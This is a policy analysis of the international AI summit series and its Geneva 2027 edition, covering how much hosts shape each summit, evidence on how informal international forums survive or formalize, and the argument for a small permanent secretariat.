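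The same terms state that sponsorship gives no influence over the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results. This matters because some likely sponsors build the systems that ministers will discuss. Sponsors could still gain access to ministers at receptions or side events. Publishing each sponsor's name and contribution would make the rule easier to check.

The motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", is broad enough to fit almost any government position on AI. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, was more specific when he told an industry audience in September 2026 that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He also favours as little regulation as possible.

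In October, members of the Swiss parliament from all six parliamentary groups asked the government to make global AI risks the focus of the 2027 Geneva summit, provide more resources and work towards verifiable results (Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*). In November, the government opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). Much of the public debate about the summit's agenda is therefore taking place within Swiss politics, where other governments have no vote.

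Rösti wants some continuity. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that he is aiming for a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later in the United Arab Emirates. If the Emirates co-chair in Geneva, they will have a reason to care what the declaration says, but they could still replace it with one of their own.

### Commitment and continuity

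Velasco and colleagues see an advantage in letting hosts design their own summits. A leader who can shape a summit around national interests will put more effort and prestige into it, and negotiators can use that attention to get promises from other governments. Sunak and Macron put a good deal of personal effort into their summits, and a standard format with a fixed agenda might have interested them less. But Velasco and colleagues acknowledge in their memo that the early successes may have come from the determination of particular leaders rather than the flexible format.

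The host's freedom also produces summits that differ in form and results, so a later host may neglect what an earlier one started. Velasco adds that senior people cannot attend every meeting on AI and are less likely to choose a series whose purpose keeps changing. A host's enthusiasm could therefore raise attendance at one summit but make it harder to attract people to the next.

The Geneva summit does not fit either argument neatly. Switzerland was free to design its own event and planned a smaller one without leaders, so freedom does not guarantee political commitment. But a cheaper summit may encourage countries that could not afford one on the Indian scale to volunteer as hosts, which would help the series continue. Switzerland also meets the memo's recommendation to favour neutral venues, where rival powers are more likely to attend.

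The memo proposes a compromise that divides the agenda. A committee of leading AI countries would plan the work on advanced AI several years ahead, while each host would choose the other subjects and keep the final say over its summit's results. A host could therefore accept the committee's agenda and then produce nothing on it, but removing the host's final say would make hosting less attractive. A milder remedy would be to add a co-chair from another country, as the G20's anti-corruption group does, who can keep work going while the host still runs the summit.

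### Telling a host's choice from a wider shift

When a summit adopts a new theme, the host may have imposed it, or governments may have changed their minds together. Comparing the summit texts with what the same governments did elsewhere can help separate the two explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of text about severe risks fell by 50 percentage points between two AI summits, and by 20 points in G7 and OECD documents over the same period. About 30 points would then need an explanation specific to the summits. The host's influence would be an obvious candidate, but a change in the guest list could also contribute. The host may have caused that change too, since inviting sixty more developing countries would probably increase interest in access to AI.

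The Seoul summit provides some evidence of a host's influence. It took place less than seven months after Bletchley, with much the same participants and with Biden and Sunak still in office, yet its agenda covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. The Paris summit also provides some evidence, because France had chosen its broad programme before Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Participants may have asked for these changes after Bletchley, and records of the preparatory talks would help settle this.

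The later disappearance of the word "safety" looks more like part of a wider shift than India's choice as host. The British and American testing institutes and their international network had all dropped the word from their names before the New Delhi summit, and India made none of those decisions. India may have preferred other subjects anyway, but the governments it was writing for had already become less keen on the word.

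A host's influence should also fade when the host changes. If Britain restores the G20's development work and readmits South Africa in 2027, with nearly the same governments taking part, then the narrowing in 2026 was mostly an American choice. The AI summits offer no comparison this clear. Only Britain has hosted twice, and it co-hosted the second summit with South Korea.

The Geneva summit could be a better test of the host's influence. The Swiss government settled its strategy in August 2026, before 22 leaders called for mandatory testing of the most advanced systems and the Security Council held its emergency meeting. If the declaration still concentrates on innovation and contains little on severe risks, that would be good evidence of the host's influence. Stronger wording on those risks would be harder to interpret, because the pressure for it could have come from other governments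 or from the Swiss parliament. Successive drafts would show when it was added, and the negotiators' comments could show who asked for it.

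## How informal forums end, survive or become formal

A host that loses interest in an AI summit can change its subject or cancel it, and no other government would have to take over. Governments can end an informal forum by not organizing the next meeting, whereas a state that wants to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention must give notice and explain its reasons. Nobody's salary depends on an informal forum's survival either. Such forums therefore look easy to abandon, and one might expect most to disappear within a few years.

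Most have lasted much longer than that. Vabulas and Snidal traced what had become of the 149 informal organizations in their dataset by 2017.

| Outcome by 2017 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 | 63% |
| Gained a secretariat only | 21 | 14% |
| Gained a treaty only | 4 | 3% |
| Gained both | 11 | 7% |
| Died without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 528 formal organizations founded between 1815 and 2015, of which 178 had ceased to exist. That is 34%, compared with 13% of the informal ones.

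Informal bodies were more likely to formalize than to end. Of the 36 that formalized, 32 gained a secretariat and only 15 a treaty. The 11 that gained both took more than 20 years on average, but one extreme case raises this average. The Inter-American System of States took 122 years to become the Organization of American States. If the average for all 11 was 21 years, the other ten took about 11 years on average.

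### Why informal forums last

Vabulas and Snidal suggest that informal forums last because governments can easily adapt them. Germany, France and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with political reconciliation. Ten years later they were using it to support Poland's entry into the EU. The relationship cooled after Poland elected a nationalist government in 2015, and in 2018 Angela Merkel tried to revive the Triangle to discuss energy, Russia and refugees. A formal organization might have needed a new mandate at each of these points, and staff hired for one job might have resisted moving to the next.

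An informal forum is also easy to neglect. Closing a formal organization requires a decision, because governments have to dismiss its staff and deal with its building and debts. They can leave an informal one alone for several years and return to it when they have a use for it. The dataset's coding rules allow such breaks.

### Problems with the comparison

Informal organizations are younger than formal ones, so they have had less time to die, as Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge. The 94 that were still informal in 2017 had an average age of 19. Suppose both kinds of organization have a 1% chance of dying each year. About 17% will have died after 19 years, and about 33% after 40. If formal organizations have had an average of 40 years in which to die, age alone could produce most of the gap. The older formal organizations also had to survive the world wars, whereas governments founded most of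 the informal ones after 1990.

The share of forums counted as dead also depends on how death is defined. Unless a forum's history gives a clear end date, Vabulas and Snidal count it as dead only after ten years without activity. A forum that last met in 2010 and then faded away would still have counted as alive in 2017. With a limit of five years, the share of dead forums rises from 13% to 18%. Even well-documented endings can be hard to date. Some historians think the Concert of Europe was over by 1823, while others would accept any of several later dates up to 1914; the dataset uses 1856.

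The most serious problem is that forums which failed early are unlikely to appear in the dataset. The definition requires repeated meetings, and a forum that met only twice may have left few records. The G7 is included because its first summit, held at Rambouillet and planned as a single event, led to others. Without a second summit, Rambouillet would have counted as a one-off conference, and the dataset would not have recorded the end of a forum.

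Survival is also a low standard, since the AI summit series would count as surviving even if ministers met in Geneva in 2027 and agreed on nothing. In a 2018 study of economic organizations, Julia Gray argued that many do little of what their members founded them to do, and she classed more than a third of her sample as "zombies". Vabulas and Snidal cite her work to explain why formal organizations can survive in this state, since their staff have a strong interest in keeping them open. An informal forum has no staff to defend it, so its survival might be better evidence that governments find it useful. But a minister may attend a summit mainly because other ministers will be there, and a host may hold one for the publicity.

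### A rough estimate of the yearly risk

The survival figures suggest that an informal organization has roughly a 1.1% chance of ending in any given year. This estimate divides the 19 organizations that ended by the 1,786 years that the 94 survivors had existed in total (94 organizations × an average age of 19 years).

This is an upper estimate for the deaths on record, because it leaves out the years the other 55 bodies spent as informal bodies. If each spent 15 years that way, which is an invented figure, the total rises to 2,611 years and the risk falls to about 0.7%. Counting a body as dead after five idle years would instead raise the estimate to about 1.5%.

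At a rate of 1.1% a year, a forum would have about a 5% chance of ending within five years. This figure is a poor guide to the AI summits, which are three years old, because it is an average over organizations that are mostly much older. With a new forum, it is not yet clear whether governments will keep attending once its founders lose interest or leave office.

The early risk could be far higher than it looks if the data omit forums that failed quickly. For example, 20 of 100 new forums might stop after one or two meetings and never enter the data. If the other 80 each had a 1.1% risk of ending per year, about four of them would end within five years. A researcher who saw only those 80 would put the five-year death rate at 5%, when the true rate was 24%.

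The AI summits' own record is too short to replace the estimate. Governments continued the series after Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, but a series with a one-in-three chance of ending after each summit would still continue past three summits about 30% of the time.

### Four forums that changed or ended

Individual cases are more useful than the average here, because they show what causes a forum to stop or change.

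| Forum | Active as a separate forum | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits | 2010–2016 | Leaders ended the series and gave the work to other bodies | They had treated it as a limited project |
| Summit for Democracy | 2021–2024 | No fourth summit followed the third | Its sponsor left office |
| Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe | 1973–1994 | It became a permanent organization | Members gave it work that needed staff |
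| Global Partnership on AI | 2020–2024 | It merged with the OECD's work on AI | The two overlapped |

President Barack Obama proposed the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2009 as part of an effort to keep uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. About fifty countries took part in the summits, which were held every two years. The task was fairly specific, and countries could show results. Ukraine, for example, shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium days before the 2012 summit in Seoul. In 2016 the leaders ended the series in that form and gave action plans to five bodies, including the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol. Senior officials continued to meet, but leaders no longer met regularly on nuclear security. The series might have struggled to continue anyway, because Obama was about to leave office and Russia had stayed away from the last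 summit.

The Summit for Democracy depended more on one leader. Joe Biden promised it during his election campaign and held the first one online in December 2021. The United States co-hosted the second with four other governments, and South Korea held the third in March 2024, but no government took on a fourth before Biden left office. Donald Trump showed no interest in reviving the series. If nobody formally ends it, it will not count as dead under the ten-year rule until 2034.

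A forum can survive the loss of its sponsor if other governments need it enough. Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, describe the Ukraine Defence Contact Group, which 57 states and the EU formed in April 2022 after Russia's veto had paralysed the UN Security Council. The United States chaired the group until the Trump administration gave up the role in early 2025. Britain took over the chair and later shared it with Germany. Ukraine's supporters still had weapons to deliver, which was a more urgent reason to keep meeting than most governments had for holding another democracy summit.

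The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe began in 1973 as talks between the Soviet bloc, the West and neutral countries. Thirty-five states signed its Final Act in Helsinki in 1975 and held long follow-up meetings without a permanent office. After the Cold War, members wanted it to observe elections and send missions to places at risk of conflict. This required permanent staff, so in 1990 they agreed to create a small secretariat. In 1995 the conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Vabulas and Snidal list it among the bodies that gained both a treaty and a secretariat, but it is still based on political declarations, not a treaty. The Arctic Council, another of their examples, also began with a declaration, so the count of 11 such bodies may be a little high.

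The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France launched with other governments in 2020 to connect AI research with policy, is an imperfect comparison. The OECD housed its secretariat from the beginning, and Velasco and colleagues call it a formal organization. Most of its members also belonged to the OECD, which had its own AI programme. In July 2024 governments merged the partnership with that programme and kept the partnership's name, ending its independence although nobody had rejected its aims.

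### The AI summits after their founders

The AI summits have already survived their first host's departure from office, the kind of loss that probably ended the Summit for Democracy. Rishi Sunak lost the British election in July 2024, and France held the next summit seven months later. Yoon Suk Yeol, his co-chair for the Seoul summit, lost office in April 2025. Emmanuel Macron's last term ends in May 2027, so none of the leaders who hosted the first three summits should still be in office when the fifth opens. The series is less vulnerable to any one election because it has had several sponsors in succession.

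Announcing hosts through 2028 also helps the series survive, since Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates would now have to withdraw publicly to avoid hosting. But the announcements cover only two more summits, and neither government has a treaty obligation to hold one.

American interest in the series has been less steady than other countries' willingness to host it. The United States refused to endorse the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Just before the New Delhi declaration, Chatham House noted that the United States had not backed the International AI Safety Report and that political interest in global cooperation on AI was declining. The series could continue without the United States, as the G20 did in Johannesburg. In Gray's terms, it would then be closer to a zombie than to a dead organization, because it would still meet but have little chance of limiting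 the most powerful American systems.

The United States also has its own forum, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, rare earths and AI. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunities at Pax Silica's second summit in June 2026. The US government is evidently willing to hold large international meetings on AI when it chooses the subject, so a dislike of summits does not fully explain its reluctance elsewhere.

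### Competition from the United Nations

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the Geneva exhibition centre that is due to host the AI summit a year later. All 193 UN members could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, about a month before the Geneva summit. Ministers from small countries, who have limited time and travel budgets, may not want to attend both.

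The two forums also address similar subjects. Tanner and colleagues list the Dialogue's four themes as the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights and oversight. The Bletchley summit would have overlapped with only some of these themes. The Paris and New Delhi summits, which had longer guest lists and wider programmes, overlapped with most of them. The more the AI summits try to include every country and subject, the harder it becomes to explain why governments need them as well as the United Nations.

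Overlap contributed to the Global Partnership's merger, but the AI summits would be harder to absorb. If the series merged with the United Nations or the OECD, it could lose the United States or China, the two countries it most needs. The United States sent only a senior adviser to speak at the Dialogue, and the White House opposes a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. A merger with the OECD is also unlikely because China is not a member.

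The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. It has a mandate to meet only once more, whereas the UN scientific panel that advises it has a three-year term. At a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized, some experts saw the Dialogue's first meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. The AI summits are planned further ahead, with hosts for two more meetings.

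The Dialogue might help the summits find a clearer purpose. In the more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session, governments were the only group to put building up countries' skills and resources first, while most other groups put safety first. If the United Nations concentrated on access and training, the summits could return to the risks of advanced AI. The scientific work may be harder to divide, since Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and also co-chairs the UN panel. If governments kept only the panel, the summits would lose the report, the product that has done most to connect one meeting with the next.

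China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is another possible rival. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it. According to the experts at the closed discussion, no Western countries and few African ones took part. Some of the experts thought it was more for show than a clear commitment.

### The case for a small permanent team

A secretariat could help the AI summits do more. That is a better reason to create one than keeping the summits alive, since the survival figures include 94 informal organizations that had managed without one. Velasco and colleagues, who included Duncan Snidal, recommended in January 2025 that a small core team stay in place for several summits while each host added its own people. The team would keep records, handle communications and check whether governments had followed up on earlier promises. It could grow if the series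 took on more work, and it would make hosting easier for countries with fewer officials to spare.

The memo recommended that, within six months, governments begin setting up this structure and name hosts for the next three summits. Governments have since named the three hosts, although more slowly than the memo proposed, but they have not set up the structure. Naming hosts did not require them to give up control over future summits. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues argue that the lack of lasting arrangements limits the series' long-term effect on policy, and they renew the case for a more durable secretariat.

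A permanent team could also help if a host withdrew. Chile gave up hosting the 2019 UN climate conference about a month before it was due to open, because of unrest at home. Spain offered Madrid as a replacement, and the conference opened there on the original date. The UN climate secretariat already had the agenda, the documents and the list of delegates. If Switzerland withdrew a month before the Geneva summit, another government would have to get these from Swiss officials or start again.

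The Clean Energy Ministerial, a yearly meeting of energy ministers that began in 2010, is a precedent. Its host changes each year, as in the AI series. At their sixth meeting, in Mexico, its members decided to strengthen the forum, and at the seventh, in San Francisco in 2016, they set up a multilateral secretariat. The International Energy Agency houses the secretariat, which the Clean Energy Ministerial's *Who we are* page describes as "a small, flexible team". Ministers met in Beijing the following year, even though the new American president was much less interested in clean energy. The secretariat did not drive them away, though they might have met without it.

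Money should not be a serious obstacle. If ten staff cost 200,000 Swiss francs each a year, twenty governments could cover the two million francs by contributing 100,000 each. The total would be a third of what Switzerland expects the core of the Geneva summit to cost.

### What formalizing might cost

Velasco and colleagues recommend a core team in their memo, but they think the main difficulty is keeping governments politically committed, and that this matters more than any particular design. Permanent structures require governments to give up some autonomy, and overly rigid rules could keep some countries away. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) likewise describes limits on delegation as one of the main advantages of informal bodies for their members. A stronger secretariat would remove some of what made the AI summits attractive.

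Velasco and colleagues warn that whoever houses a secretariat may gain influence over it, and that members may not trust the host organization. For the AI summits, even a modest proposal for a record-keeping staff could start a dispute between the United States and China over who hosts it. Each government may also prefer to wait if it expects to be in a stronger position later.

Another advantage of waiting is that governments can still create a secretariat later, but may be unable to undo the decision if they create one too early. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organization that has turned back into an informal one.

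But delay also has a risk. Downie, in *How Do Informal International Organisations Govern Over Time?*, suggests that an informal organization's way of working becomes harder to change as people get used to it, even when they doubt it is effective. He based this proposal on interviews with G20 officials and three pilot cases on energy and climate finance, so the evidence is fairly narrow. If he is right, each new host that builds its own temporary team will make a permanent one a little less likely.

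### When governments give a forum more authority

Research on formal organizations suggests when governments might drop their opposition to a permanent secretariat. Hooghe and Marks, like the functionalists, expect larger organizations and those with broader remits to need more delegation. They also note that an organization can have a strong, independent secretariat while every member keeps its veto. A government that fears being outvoted therefore has less reason to oppose a secretariat than it might think.

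*Discovering Cooperation* proposes that organizations with open-ended founding agreements gain authority over time. Members meet new problems, adopt policies on them and then need staff to carry out the policies. How far this goes depends partly on the member states' political systems. The AI summits have a very open-ended purpose and have added subjects quickly, but they have hardly begun to adopt the joint policies that are supposed to create a need for staff. Members of the European security conference came to need staff when they decided to observe elections, which they could not do with only declarations and a rotating host.

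Governments could give the AI summits similar work, such as keeping a shared register of serious AI incidents or regularly checking companies' safety promises. Someone would have to do this work between summits. The security incidents of 2026 have made such tasks easier to justify, though governments have so far preferred to discuss them elsewhere.

An informal forum can take on more work without creating a secretariat. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* notes that governments have expanded their use of the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group from crisis management to continuing work on many subjects, without giving them permanent staff. Officials from the member countries do much of what a secretariat would do. The AI summits cannot yet use this arrangement because they have no settled membership.

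The least demanding option would be for past and future hosts to lend a few officials to a shared team for two or three summits. Staff on loan would not make the series a formal organization under Vabulas and Snidal's coding rules, and governments could recall them if the arrangement failed. The team could start by helping to find a host for 2029. The memo recommends choosing hosts two years ahead, so the Geneva summit would be a natural place to announce the 2029 host.
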